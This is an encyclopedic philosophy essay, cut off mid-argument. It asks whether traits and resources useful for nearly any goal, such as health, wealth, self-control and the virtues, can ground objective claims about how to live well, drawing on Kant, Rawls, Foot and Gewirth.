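# Whether general ability to achieve goals can ground objective claims about how to live well

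## The argument from usefulness for any goal

People want very different things from life, and philosophers have long asked whether some ways of living are still better than others as a matter of fact, not just a matter of taste. One answer begins with traits and resources that help with almost any goal. Health, money, self-control and skill in choosing means are useful to a parent, a novelist and a politician, even if they disagree about what matters in life. If so, a life that builds these up looks better than one that squanders them. Critics reply that a thing can only be useful for some goal, so nobody can judge a means without knowing what it is for.

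Parents already reason this way. Kant remarked in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785) that parents cannot know which ends their children will take up later in life, so they have them taught many things and try to give them skill in the use of means to "all sorts of arbitrary ends." A father who makes his daughter practice arithmetic and finish her homework expects both to help her achieve whatever goals she later adopts, even bad ones.

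### Three lives

A gambler is deep in debt and breaks every plan he makes. A planner is solvent, healthy, and usually finishes what she starts. A monk owns nothing because of a vow and keeps a strict daily rule. Here is roughly how well placed each of them is to achieve five goals.

| Goal | Gambler | Planner | Monk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising children | Badly: the rent money goes on bets | Well | Not at all: his vows rule it out |
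| Writing a novel | Badly: he drops every draft | Well | Well: quiet hours and a steady routine |
| Winning office | Badly: his debts are a gift to any opponent | Well | Badly: no money and no party |
| Contemplation | Badly: creditors keep calling | Fairly well, though she has much to look after | Very well |
| Helping the poor | Badly: he needs help himself | Well: she can give money and time | Well: he can give time and labor |

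The planner does better than the gambler in every row. This comparison is attractive because it doesn't require deciding whether novels matter more than children. Compared with the monk, the planner is ahead for children and for office, behind for contemplation, and close in the remaining rows. Whether the rows can be combined into an overall score is a technical problem about measuring ability, and the choice of rows already affects the result. Adding fasting and solitary prayer, for example, would improve the monk's column.

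His column also separates self-control from money. The planner has both, while he has no money and at least as much self-control as she does.

### Ends, means and what is good for someone

An end, or goal, is something a person aims at, and a final end is one they aim at for its own sake. A means is anything that helps bring about an end, and it has instrumental value to the extent that it helps. Things worth having for their own sake have final value. In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle used this distinction to rule out wealth as the good people should aim at in life, since wealth is "merely useful and for the sake of something else." The argument from usefulness counts wealth when comparing lives, but only as something useful, so Aristotle's remark is not yet an objection to it.

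A means can help in several ways, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives an example of each. Flicking a switch causes a room to light up. Playing one measure is part of playing a sonata. Registering for a conference is a precondition of attending it, and vaccination prevents an illness that might have ruined a school year. Some means only improve the odds. The monk's poverty is part of the life he aims at, as the measure is part of the sonata, so money would hinder him.

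General-purpose means are resources and traits that help with many different goals. A person's general ability is how well placed they are to achieve many kinds of goals, including goals they do not now have. The table is meant to compare this ability.

Instrumental rationality is skill and consistency in choosing means to one's ends, whatever those ends are. The philosopher John Broome gives the example of a man in a burning hotel who lacks it. The man intends to live and knows that the open window is the only way out, but he sits on the windowsill singing until he burns to death. None of his beliefs is false. The gambler fails in a similar way, but more slowly. He intends to clear his debts and knows that he must stay away from the tables to do so, but he goes back to them.

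Well-being is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes this from moral value using the example of a gift to charity. The gift may be morally good, and good for the people it reaches, but whether it is good for the giver is an open question. Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into three families. Hedonists hold that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain, desire theorists that it is getting what one wants, and objective-list theorists that certain things, such as friendship or knowledge, are good for a person whether or not that person wants them.

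### The five steps

The argument then runs as follows.

1. Some traits and resources raise a person's ability to achieve nearly any end.
2. Everyone has ends.
3. What raises a person's ability to achieve their ends is good for them.
4. So these traits and resources are good for anyone.
5. So a way of living that builds them is better than one that wastes them.

Step 2 is the least controversial. But step 1 is about "nearly any end" and step 4 is about "anyone", and something can help with nearly any end without helping everyone, or even most people. Suppose wealth helped with 990 of every 1,000 ends a person might have. Every member of a monastery could still be devoted to one of the other ten. Steps 1 to 3 strictly support only the claim that these traits and resources are good for people whose own ends they serve. Extending that claim to most people requires a further fact about what most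 people want.

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin starts from the common view that a person has an instrumental reason to do something exactly when doing it promotes one of their goals. Someone who wants to stay dry has a reason to put up an umbrella, unless it is full of holes. Someone who wants to get wet has no such reason. Sharadin argues that people could still share an instrumental reason however much their goals differ. The example is a magic button whose only effect is that whoever presses it immediately achieves one of their goals. Everyone would have a reason to press it, and to go on pressing it, whatever they wanted. Health and savings are a bit like the button, except that they help with many goals but not all.

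Sharadin finds the same pattern in several well-known arguments. On a common reading, Kant grounds the duty to help others partly on the fact that limited creatures will sometimes need help themselves, whatever their goals. John Rawls lists goods that any rational person would want. Christine Korsgaard argues that every rational agent has a reason to value their own capacity for having goals, and Mark Schroeder looks for moral reasons within a theory on which all reasons for action depend on desires. Some philosophers also explain the authority of evidence by arguing that believing what the evidence supports is useful for almost any purpose.

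### Three strengths of "objective"

Someone who calls the planner's life objectively better than the gambler's could mean a weak claim or a very strong one.

The weakest is a causal claim, a true statement about what brings about what. For example, people who keep to plans finish more novels, and lenders charge more to people who default. Such claims are true whatever anyone wants, so they are objective in the plainest sense, but they contain no advice. Kant observed that the physician's instructions for curing a patient and the poisoner's instructions for killing one are "of equal value in this respect," since each set is perfectly suited to its purpose. The gambler can agree with every causal claim about gambling and still place another bet without contradicting himself.

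A conditional claim is a claim that something is good, or that a person ought to do it, given a certain end. Kant called the "ought" version a hypothetical imperative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the modern example "if you intend to go to law school, take the admission test." This command doesn't apply to someone with no end that the test would serve. Most conditional claims are easy to escape in this way, but the argument from usefulness depends on an unusual kind that holds for almost every set of goals. For example, a gambler who gives up on his novel still has a reason to stay out of debt if he wants to be a decent father, run for the town council, or just sleep.

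A goal-independent claim is stronger still. It is the claim that something is good for a person, or that they have a reason to do it, whatever their ends are. Kant thought that morality consists of commands of this sort. For example, the command to help someone who is drowning nearby applies to you, and you have a reason to obey it, whether or not a rescue serves any of your ends. Philippa Foot pointed out that a rule can apply to someone whatever their ends are without giving them a reason to comply. A rule of etiquette applies even to a guest who cares nothing for etiquette, but it may give that guest no reason to follow it. For the gambler, the goal-independent claim is that self-control would be good for him even if he wanted ruin more than anything else.

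Causal claims alone do not support step 4, because "good for" does not appear in them. The argument needs at least conditional claims that hold for almost every set of goals. Many people who use the argument want goal-independent claims instead. As Sharadin explains, Schroeder looks for moral reasons because everyone is supposed to have them, and Korsgaard argues from the value of having goals to a commitment to morality as part of being an agent. Claims that hold for only almost every set of goals would be awkward for either project, because if the reason not to be cruel were like that, a few people would have no such reason.

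There seem to be two ways to close the gap. One is to find something with no exceptions, like the magic button. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, doubts that any such action exists. In *Invisible Frameworks* (2008), he notes that whatever a button does, a mind could have the goal of not pressing it. The monk's vow is a human example, since refusing money is part of his goal. Korsgaard's candidate, the capacity to have goals, may be harder to refuse than a button. The other way is to say that self-control or health is good in itself. That might be true, but then the conclusion no longer rests on its usefulness.

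### Where goals differ and conflict

Step 1 claims that some traits and resources help with nearly any end, so someone has to decide how to count ends. Yudkowsky grants that "How many agents do this?" has the same correct answer whoever asks, but it has one only after someone has decided how much weight to give each possible agent and how to divide behavior into kinds. Counting ends requires similar decisions, such as whether "religious devotion" is one end or several hundred.

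Usefulness also varies among people who share a goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's example of Professor Procrastinate, who ought to review a book. He cannot do so without accepting the commission, but he is very unlikely to write the review even if he accepts. His counterpart, Professor Dispatch, would very likely write it. Accepting is a necessary means for both men, but a much better one for Dispatch. Similarly, a thousand dollars helps a planner toward whatever she wants, while a gambler may just lose it. Self-control has a stronger claim than money to being useful for any goal, since a monk relies on it as heavily as a planner does.

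Step 3, that whatever raises a person's ability to achieve their ends is good for them, is hard to defend when the ends are bad. The same encyclopedia entry describes a madman whose strongest desire is to set off a nuclear war and who knows that a certain button will do it. On a desire-based theory of reasons, he ought to press the button. On a value-based theory, which ties reasons to what is worth pursuing, he presumably ought not. Theories of well-being also disagree about whether good health and a cool head are good for him. A desire theorist has grounds to say yes, because they help him get what he wants. For a hedonist, the answer depends on whether getting it would please him. An objective-list theorist would look for goods such as friendship or knowledge, which the result is unlikely to include. Robert Adams, in *Well-being and excellence*, accepts that usefulness is obviously important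 but thinks the deeper questions for ethics concern the ends that useful things serve.

Even a good end may not make every means to it good. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a college could improve its policies only by killing the old don who blocks every change, and some philosophers deny that this gives anyone even a weak reason to kill him. Ruthlessness helps with many ends, including admirable ones, so step 3 as it stands implies that it is good for whoever has it. One person's ends can also conflict. The gambler wants to clear his debts, but he also wants the thrill of gambling. More self-control would help him do the first but get in the way of the second, and "their ends" in step 3 doesn't specify which of these ends counts.

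Step 5 moves from useful things to whole ways of living, where pursuing means can leave too little room for ends. In a case the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Ryan Millsap, Kenny has reason to bake a loaf and a cake for a display about Marie Antoinette. Baking a giant loaf would give him the loaf but use up the flour for the cake. Similarly, a planner could reach sixty with savings, good health and three languages, but without having written a first chapter. Yudkowsky raises a related objection to the blogger Roko's proposal that people should value for its own sake whatever a large majority of possible agents would do as a means. Almost everyone finds travel useful, so people following the proposal would drive around with no destination. Sylvan's *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* begins with Hannah Arendt's version of the worry: "utility established as meaning generates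 meaninglessness."

Defenders of step 5 can fairly reply that they never recommended building up ability without limit. Someone who builds up savings and then spends them on a novel has wasted nothing and is still better placed than the gambler. But this reply narrows step 5 to lives that differ in general ability and are otherwise about equal, and the gambler may say that his life is not otherwise equal, since he has enjoyed it more.

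The word "better" in step 5 also has two readings. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes things that are good for a particular person from things that are good from everyone's point of view. The planner's money and discipline may be good for her and bad for the candidate running against her. A critic named Carl raised this problem with Roko, using the example of two agents, one who wants as much suffering as possible and one who wants as much pleasure as possible. Each wants its own side to become more able, and each would accept less ability overall if that advanced its own aims. Roko answered that the claim had only been about each agent "considered in isolation."

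Another commenter, Marcello, added that destroying every agent with different aims also looks useful for nearly any goal, and nobody concludes that it is right. A third commenter objected that doing so usually takes far too many resources to be useful. Roko's qualification avoids the contradiction between the two agents, but step 5 still ranks lives one at a time, so a town where forty planners all run for mayor needs some other principle.

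## Resources and traits that serve any plan of life

Some philosophers have tried to move from claims about "nearly any end" to claims about "anyone" by looking for things a person needs to carry out any plan at all. Rawls proposed a list of resources in *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999), and Philippa Foot argued for a list of character traits in "Moral Beliefs" (1959). Both later replaced these claims with ones that depend less on usefulness.

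### What a rational plan requires

Rawls started from the ordinary word "good." A good watch keeps accurate time and is not too heavy, because those are properties it is rational to want in a watch. On his account, something is good for a particular person if it has the properties it is rational for that person to want, given their abilities, circumstances and plan of life, and if the plan is itself rational. The definition is morally neutral, so someone can call an assassin good, meaning that the assassin has the skills it is rational to want in one, without approving of assassination.

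A plan of life is a person's ordered scheme of long-term ends. It schedules activities so that pursuing one aim does not interfere with another. To reach a rational plan, a person rejects alternatives that are less likely to succeed or that include fewer of their aims, until no remaining alternative would be better. A person can apply this test without judging whether the aims are worth having. Rawls imagined an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass, and who supports himself by solving difficult mathematical problems. If that is the man's nature and nothing can change it, then counting grass is what is good for him.

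People with very different final ends need some of the same things to pursue them, which Rawls called primary goods. The social ones are rights and liberties, powers and opportunities, income and wealth, and self-respect, by which he meant a sense of one's own worth. The natural ones include health, vigor, intelligence and imagination. Society affects how much of these natural goods people have but can't distribute them directly. Rawls assumed that a rational person would prefer more of the social primary goods to less, whatever else that person wanted, because people with more of them can generally expect more success in carrying out their intentions.

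Rawls called the theory behind this list the thin theory of the good because it relies on rational choice and general facts about human life, without any principles of justice. Including them would have made his argument circular, since he wanted to derive the principles of justice from what people would choose in an "original position," an imagined agreement among people who don't know their own talents, their place in society or their plan of life. Someone who doesn't know whether she will be a novelist or a nun has no obvious basis for choosing one set of institutions over another. Primary goods give her one, because she can assume that more liberty and income will help. She is in much the same position as the parents in Kant's example, except that the ends she doesn't know are her own.

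Rawls's use of the list is more modest than step 5 of the argument from usefulness. He used primary goods to compare people's shares in a just society. One of his principles allows inequalities of income and authority only if they improve the prospects of the worst off, so he needed an index of primary goods to identify the worst off and tell whether a reform helps them. He considered the objection that a theory of justice ought to look at results, because people find happiness in carrying out their plans and not in holding the means. He answered that people can agree on who has more income and authority, but can't expect to agree on whose plan of life is worth more. He therefore declined to measure how much satisfaction people get from their shares, or to rank their ideas of the good.

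Suppose the gambler and the planner inherit the same sum. They score equally on the index. A year later the gambler has lost his money. The index shows that he is poorer, but not that he has lived worse, which would need a separate argument.

### Plans that wealth and liberty suit badly

A monk who has vowed to own nothing is the obvious counterexample to the claim that wealth serves any plan of life. Rawls's initial answer was that nobody has to accept a larger share, and that having the option does no harm. This shows at most that wealth is harmless to the monk, but it must be good for him if the argument from usefulness is to succeed.

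Even the claim that having more resources does a person no harm is doubtful when everyone around him has more too. In a 1973 review, Thomas Nagel argued that primary goods are not equally valuable for all conceptions of the good. They help people who want to follow their own path more than people who believe that a good life is possible only in a particular kind of community. In a village where everyone prays, works and eats together, a higher income and an easy way out may benefit each villager who wants something else. But if enough of them leave, the others lose the life they wanted and can't use their extra money to restore it.

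Adina Schwartz made a related point in the same year. According to Piper's summary in *Rawls's Instrumentalism*, Schwartz argued that assuming people prefer more primary goods leads to a society built on a preference for more wealth. Someone who discovered that she was a socialist could not accept that society. Michael Teitelman had argued in 1972 that Rawls put an individualist picture of human beings into the original position, so its liberal results were unsurprising. Pettit, in *A Theory of Justice?*, attributed the supposedly universal choice to the kind of upbringing dominant in Western democracies.

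Piper notices that objections like Nagel's and Schwartz's assume that the people in the original position are mature adults who will live in the society they choose, remember choosing it, and find that it offends their convictions. A defender of Rawls could reject this assumption, since the original position is only a device for working out principles. But this defense doesn't help the argument from usefulness, which is about actual adults who already have convictions, such as the monk who took his vow years ago.

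Rawls replied to several of these critics in "Fairness to Goodness" (1975), denying that people in the original position must be individualists. They may turn out to have communal or religious aims, and a just society leaves them free to form associations around those aims. It gives ways of life a fair chance to attract followers, but does not promise that all of them will flourish. If a conception of the good cannot keep its adherents under equal freedom and mutual toleration, he thought, people should ask whether it was viable and whether its passing is a loss. He returned to the charge of bias in *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good*, saying that critics misunderstood his theory if they thought it could use only instrumental ideas of the good. Kymlicka (1989) also defended liberalism in *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality*. He argued that three versions of the complaint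 about individualism misinterpret liberal theory, although they raise questions about culture that both liberals and their critics had ignored.

These replies may work as a defense of a theory of justice, since institutions can be fair even if they suit some ways of life better than others. But the argument from usefulness needs the stronger claim that money and liberty help with every plan, and Rawls's reply about ways of life that die out under free institutions is hard to reconcile with that claim. If the village empties because its young people can afford to leave, their money and freedom worked against the plans of those who stayed.

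Liberty seems to serve the monk better than wealth does. Freedom of religion protects him from a king who wants the abbey's land, and without it he might not be able to keep his rule. Wealth may also serve him indirectly, since monks need somewhere to live and somebody has to own it. But the monk may have wanted a vow he could never take back. If the courts refuse to enforce vows, he keeps a freedom he was trying to give up, and he has to resist leaving every time the rule becomes hard.

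In *Revisability and Rational Choice* (1975), Buchanan tried to answer Rawls's critics by arguing that rational people know they can be wrong about what is worth pursuing, so it is rational for them to want the means of revising their ends as well as achieving them. Liberty, education and some money allow a person to learn about other ways of living and adopt one. For example, a monk who loses his faith at forty will need a trade and somewhere to sleep, so it would be reckless for him to make sure at twenty that he could never have either.

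That gives the monk a reason to want some primary goods even though his present plan has no use for them. But he needs only enough to be able to change plans, which may not be much. And if his plan is to depend on God for everything, keeping a savings account in case he changes his mind already betrays that plan a little. He can admit that he might be mistaken and still judge that preparing for that possibility would compromise his plan too much, much as people who marry for life don't usually keep other partners in mind in case the marriage fails.

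The economist Amartya Sen raised a different problem, which affects even people who want money. He argued in his 1979 lecture "Equality of What?" that an index of primary goods overlooks how much people differ in what they can do with them. A man who uses a wheelchair may have the same income and rights as his neighbor but be able to do less, because he has to spend on ramps and taxis what his neighbor spends on travel. Sen proposed comparing people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be. Lehning (1990), in *Liberalism and Capabilities*, also doubts whether Rawls secured the conditions in which each citizen can fulfill their own conception of the good. Lehning finds the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's solution problematic too, and turns to Sen's.

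Sen's point partly supports the argument from usefulness, because it suggests that general ability is what matters and that money was a rough stand-in for it. But it also means that we cannot establish who is better placed from a list of resources.

Rawls changed his own account in a different direction. In the preface to the revised edition, dated 1990, he wrote that the first edition had been ambiguous about whether something counts as a primary good because of the natural facts of human psychology alone or also because of a moral ideal of the person. He now chose the second. On this view, people have two moral powers, a capacity for a sense of justice and a capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good, and they have a higher-order interest in developing and using both. Primary goods meet the needs people have as free and equal citizens who cooperate over a complete life,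 "as opposed to their preferences and desires."

With this change, the monk is no longer a counterexample. As a citizen, he needs legal rights and some claim on income, whether or not he ever uses the income. But the list now depends on a claim about what citizenship requires. That claim applies to a hermit who cares nothing for citizenship only because Rawls's ideal of the person already includes him, and facts about which resources help with which goals would not have been enough to justify the list for him.

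### Traits that people need as they need hands and eyes

In "Moral Beliefs", Foot argued against the view, common among Oxford philosophers in the 1950s, that facts never settle a question of value. On that view, a person could admit every fact about an action and still refuse to call it good or bad, because the evaluation is an attitude that the facts don't determine. Foot thought evaluations have to be about something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) retells her example of a man who believes he has a duty to clasp his hands three times in an hour. Until he can connect the clasping with some human good or harm, nobody has reason to consider his belief a moral view.

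Even if goodness is connected with human good and harm, someone might still ask why they should care about it. Foot began her answer with physical injury. An injured hand or eye can't do its work, and people use their hands and eyes for nearly everything they do, so anyone who wants anything at all has a reason to want them in working order. An injury can sometimes benefit someone. A conscript who shoots himself in the foot may escape a battle that would have killed him. But he would rather have escaped with his foot intact, and Foot's point is that the damage counts against the shot even when something else outweighs it.

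Hands and eyes seem useful to everyone unless we change the basic facts of human life, for example by letting wishes come true without any action. Even a person rich enough to have servants see and carry for him would be at their mercy, and he could not be sure of keeping his money or their loyalty.

An ascetic is a harder case for this argument than the rich man. According to an ancient story, the philosopher Democritus blinded himself so that sight would not distract him from thinking. Foot could treat him like the conscript, since Democritus would presumably have kept his eyes if he could have concentrated as well with them. But a hermit might want to give up his sight as a sacrifice. Blindness has to be a loss to him to count as a sacrifice, so he would turn down its benefits if he could have them without the loss. Foot held that no rational person seeks injury for itself. That may be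 right, but it is a judgment about which wants are rational, and in the hermit's case it can't be inferred from the usefulness of eyes for getting what he wants.

The next step was to claim that people need certain virtues in the same way. Prudence is the easiest case, because anyone with a plan needs to think about how to carry it out. People also need temperance, because pleasures tempt them away from their plans, and courage, because almost any good thing eventually requires facing something frightening. Even the monk needs temperance to keep a fast, courage to nurse people through an epidemic, and prudence to avoid ruining his health.

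Georg Henrik von Wright argued in *The Varieties of Goodness* (1963) that the virtues keep passions such as fear and desire from clouding a person's judgment about what to do. A brave person may still feel afraid, but can think clearly about whether to run. Von Wright separated the self-regarding virtues, such as courage, temperance and industry, which serve the person who has them, from the other-regarding virtues, such as justice and honesty, which serve other people. It is easy to explain why anyone would want the self-regarding virtues, but it takes a further argument to show that anyone would want the other-regarding ones.

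Peter Geach, in *The Virtues* (1977), looked at what people need in order to do anything together on a large scale. People of different religions, or of none, can agree to build and run a hospital, and broadly on what should happen in it. They need prudence to plan it, courage to go on after setbacks, and temperance to resist short-term pleasures that would distract them. They also need justice, because without it they could not trust each other enough to cooperate. Hobbes had argued for peace on similar grounds. Geach's hospital is a good example of general usefulness because its builders can see that they need these traits without agreeing on the final purpose of human life.

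### Justice and the tight corner

Foot also wanted justice on her list. In 1959 she wrote that if justice did the just person no good, moralists who recommended it to him as a virtue would be committing a kind of fraud. She took the opposing view, that injustice is more profitable, from Thrasymachus, a character in Plato's *Republic*.

Foot's case for justice began with the fact that people live among others who can help or hinder almost anything they try to do. They gain a great deal from keeping promises and respecting one another's rights. An unjust man would like these gains without doing his part, so Foot asked how he is going to live. If he tells people that he does not recognize their rights, they will guard against him. If he hides it, he has to hide it from everyone close to him, which would take enormous vigilance because one unguarded remark may give him away. She added that the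 case would be different if people were like household objects, or could be beaten into obedience like donkeys.

Foot's argument that a person needs to be just depends heavily on how much power that person has. Slaveholders spent centuries trying to treat people in ways Foot says are impossible. Many feared revolt and paid for patrols, which supports her point that unjust people must stay vigilant, but many also died rich. A man who controls the army needs other people's trust less than a shopkeeper does. He also needs to be just only toward those whose help he relies on, while justice as usually understood is also owed to strangers and the weak.

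Even the shopkeeper could face what philosophers call a tight corner, a situation in which justice seriously harms the person who acts justly. Suppose the authorities accuse him of a capital crime, and he can save himself by getting an innocent man convicted. If he is just, he will refuse and die, and the trust he earned through thirty years of honesty will be of no further use to him.

Foot replied in 1959 that this objection rests on one just act taken in isolation. The man had good reason to become a just person, because of how people live and what they need from each other. But someone ready to frame an innocent man whenever the stakes are high enough is not just, so the man could not have had the trait and also kept that option open. Being just turned out badly for him, much as strong legs would for someone who walks far enough to be caught in an avalanche.

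This is a serious answer, but it leaves two gaps. First, a reason to have a trait may not be a reason to act on it now. The man in the cell can agree that he was right to become just at twenty and still ask how being just benefits him now. Second, justice may not be the best trait to choose. Suppose a second shopkeeper keeps every promise and respects every right, except when his life is at stake. Foot can say that he isn't just. But such cases are rare enough that his neighbors might never find out, and he would have nearly all the benefits of justice without having to die for it. If we judge traits by what they do for the person who has them, his looks like the better one.

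Foot later gave the tight corner as a reason for abandoning her early view, which she wrote failed over justice because a just person must be ready to go against their own interests. In *Notes to Philippa Foot*, Hacker-Wright (2026) reports that the philosopher Gavin Lawrence protested. Lawrence pointed out that she had already allowed for this in her 1959 paper, where she defended justice by its general contribution to a person's interests, not its contribution in every case. According to Lawrence, she never argued that such a defense was mistaken, but only came to think that she didn't have to give one.

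Geach made the same defense when he wrote that people need virtues as bees need stings. A bee may die from using its sting, and a man may die from being brave or just, but bees still need stings and people still need courage and justice. This is plausible about bees in general, but it is no longer a claim about what helps each individual get what it wants.

### The brave murderer

The worry about courage is that it might be useful for any goal, including murder. This is the opposite of the worry about justice, which is that a good trait might not be useful to the person who has it.

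Foot took up the case in "Virtues and Vices" (1978), where she compared virtues with poisons. Arsenic is a poison, but it doesn't act as one wherever it is found. In the same way, courage is a virtue because it has the power to produce good action, but it doesn't operate as a virtue when a murderer turns it to bad ends. The blog post *Foot on Courageous Wrongdoers* (2009) quotes the passage, in which she allows people to speak of "the courage of the murderer" and to say that the killing took courage. She found it strange, though, to call the killing an act of courage. In a later essay on von Wright, she allowed that phrase too when the evil end is far from the action, as when a soldier in an unjust war rescues his companions.

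The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a stricter reading of Foot, on which she concluded that courage is the mastery of fear in pursuit of good ends, so the murderer has only daring or boldness. Geach openly held such a view, denying that facing danger for a wicked cause is courage. Foot's passage about poison seems milder, since she writes there that the murderer turns his courage to bad ends.

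A reader of the blog post objected even to the milder version. This reader thought that a Nazi who risked his life for his cause was exercising the virtue of courage, and that recognizing virtues in bad people usefully reminds us of a common humanity. Still, the reader added, most people would prefer such men to be cowards. The blogger replied that Foot had not denied that the Nazi might be exercising the virtue. She had denied only that the virtue was operating in its characteristic way.

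Both readings of courage cause difficulty for the argument from usefulness. If courage includes having a good end, it is not a general-purpose means, because a person whose ends are bad cannot have it. Mastery of fear does help with nearly any goal, but it helps the murderer as much as the firefighter. If courage is simply mastery of fear, it is like ruthlessness, and step 3 implies that it is good for the murderer to have it. Rawls's neutral definition of "good" allows this sort of result, but the result is less welcome to anyone who hoped that usefulness would lead to a conclusion about how to live well.

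### What Foot gave up and what she kept

In "Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives" (1972), the paper that compares morality with etiquette, Foot gave up her claim that everyone has reason to be just or benevolent. She now held that a person has such reasons only if they care about what just and benevolent people care about, such as relieving suffering or seeing others treated with respect, and that someone can lack those concerns without being irrational. A man who rejects morality because he sees no reason to obey it "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency." She did not think this would ruin morality, because many people care about the suffering of others and don't need a special kind of command to make them help.

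According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Foot still held in this period that considerations of self-interest give people reasons whatever they happen to desire, and critics have often missed this. Thirty years later, she described the paper more sweepingly. In *The Grammar of Goodness* (2009), an interview with Voorhoeve, she recalled having been brash enough to say that reasons depended on desires.

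If the encyclopedia is right, the change left the case for the planner's traits largely intact. The gambler still had reason to be prudent and temperate, because it was in his interest. In 1978 Foot sorted the virtues much as von Wright had done. Courage, temperance and wisdom benefit both the person who has them and others, while justice and charity may sometimes benefit only others. She also divided wisdom into two parts. One is knowing the means to certain general good ends, such as friendship, marriage and bringing up children, which she thought anyone who cared enough could learn without being especially clever. The other is knowing what ends are worth, so as not to waste a life on wealth or fame at the expense of good relationships. The first part resembles skill in choosing means, but it is limited to good ends. The second part cannot be derived from usefulness for any goal, because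 it requires judging what the goals themselves are worth.

The middle position proved hard to defend. Foot illustrated the problem to Voorhoeve with a young smoker who doesn't care about getting lung cancer in twenty years. Most people would call this silly. But if the smoker has reason to stop despite not caring, then not all reasons come from what a person cares about, and it is hard to explain why prudence gives us reasons regardless of what we care about while justice and charity do not. Voorhoeve replied that consistency in pursuing one's own ends is at least connected with something the person cares about. Foot answered with a smoker who cares about being well dressed at forty but not about being healthy then, and who seems to be missing something even though he may be perfectly consistent.

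A defender of the argument from usefulness can reply that prudence differs from charity because healthy lungs will help the smoker with nearly any goal he may have at forty, including ones he can't now foresee. But this will motivate him only if he already cares about the goals he will have at forty. If he doesn't, usefulness for those goals is no more pressing to him than usefulness for a stranger's. Bernard Williams defended a view of reasons on which the smoker might then have no reason to stop. Foot concluded that people do have reasons that don't depend on what they already care about, and that not all of these are prudential.

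In *Natural Goodness* (2001) Foot based these reasons on what members of a species need. People already judge plants and animals this way. An owl needs good night vision, and one without it is defective whether or not anyone minds. A peacock needs the colors in its tail to attract a mate. The blue tit, as far as Foot knew, has no such use for its small patch of blue, so a bird without one is unusual but not defective. Human needs are different because people live by language, choice and cooperation. A human being can see the danger of drinking too much and control the urge, whereas an animal that liked alcohol might drink itself to death. Foot thought that people need temperance for their way of life as a deer needs swiftness, and that they also need justice and charity. In her view, a person who fails to see the force of such considerations has a defective will.

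Foot thus returned to the bee's sting, this time with a theory to support it. The theory also changed what she could say about the tight corner. She discussed a farm boy from the Sudetenland who chose to die rather than serve in the SS. On her early view, she would have had to show that a just character had been a good bet for him. She no longer had to show this on her late view, because she counted avoiding taking part in atrocities as a reason in its own right. She took the idea from Warren Quinn, who had asked why practical rationality should matter so much if it could be rational to do despicable things. She tested theories of rational choice by whether they could make sense of a decision like the farm boy's, rather than testing morality by a theory of rational choice.

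Foot later rejected step 3 of the argument from usefulness. She asked Voorhoeve to consider Frederick and Rosemary West, who abused and murdered children, and to imagine someone who made it possible for them to continue. That person would have helped the Wests get what they wanted, but surely would not have benefited them. On this view, increasing a person's ability to achieve their ends is good for them only if those ends are not evil, so the brave murderer does not benefit from his courage.

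Foot wrote that being unable to reproduce is a defect in a human being, but that choosing childlessness or even celibacy need not be a defective choice, because human good is not the same as the good of a plant or an animal. This answers critics who read her as reducing morality to survival and reproduction, but it also makes it harder to say how facts about the species settle questions about how to live. If a healthy monk may give up children for the sake of prayer, knowing what human beings typically do is not enough. Someone has to judge which departures from the typical pattern are sensible and which are defects.

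Voorhoeve pressed Foot on how much of this depends on circumstances. Lacking natural teeth is less of a problem now that there are false ones, and people's ways of life differ much more than those of owls. Foot accepted that some of it does depend on circumstances. Foxes that move into towns have less need for speed, and human standards may also shift when people change their surroundings. But she did not think fierceness was a defect in predators just because a predator in a zoo might be better off without it. She said everybody needs courage to face danger and loss. Philosophers of biology still disagree about whether species have the kind of natures her theory requires.

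Rawls stopped asking what a person needs whatever they want and asked what a citizen needs. Foot made a similar change by asking what a human being needs. Both standards apply to the monk and the gambler whether they like it or not, so they come much closer to a goal-independent claim than the original argument could. But they depend on an account of what a citizen or a human being is supposed to be, which usefulness for many goals cannot provide. When Voorhoeve asked Foot whether she had such an account of how a person should live, she admitted that the idea of the human good was difficult. She suggested starting with deprivation, since it may be easier to recognize a life that has gone without something essential than to describe a complete one.

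## What a person must value in order to act at all

Some philosophers have tried to start from the fact that people act, which assumes much less than an ideal of the citizen or the human being. The gambler bets, the planner saves and the monk prays, each for some purpose. If acting for any purpose requires a person to value certain things, then all three must value those things, whatever else they want. The argument from usefulness would then become a claim that doesn't depend on a person's particular goals.

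### Kant on talents and culture

Kant gave an early version of this argument in the *Groundwork*, the book that contains his remark about parents. He described a comfortably off man who has a useful talent but would rather enjoy himself than develop it. Kant granted that a world of such people could exist, but he thought the man could not will that everyone live this way. A rational being, he argued, necessarily wants his abilities developed because they serve him "for all sorts of possible purposes."

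The man can answer that he has no interest in all sorts of possible purposes. He has an income and likes lying in the sun. Buchanan might warn him that tastes change, but that is advice about risk, and a man who is very sure of his tastes could ignore it. Kant wanted something that holds necessarily, and he seems to have got the necessity from two ideas that don't follow from the usefulness of talents. He described abilities as given to us for all sorts of possible purposes, as if nature had intended something by them. Later in the book, he argued that neglecting one's talents fails to advance humanity, which he held to be an end in itself.

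Kant's word for building up general ability was "culture", which he defined in the *Critique of Judgment* (1790) as producing in a rational being an aptitude for whatever ends that being chooses. Its two parts are skill, which helps people carry out their purposes, and discipline, which frees the will from control by desire. The gambler may have plenty of skill, since he can work out odds in his head, but no discipline. Kant didn't think culture was good without qualification, because a villain's talents make him more dangerous.

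### Gewirth's argument from action to rights

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to derive the necessity from action alone in *Reason and Morality* (1978). Deryck Beyleveld, one of his main defenders, calls the attempt essentially Kantian. The argument goes as follows, with each step in the voice of the person acting.

1. I am acting for a purpose.
2. So I regard my purpose as good.
3. I can't expect to achieve my purposes without freedom and well-being, so I must regard these as necessary goods.
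4. So I must have freedom and well-being.
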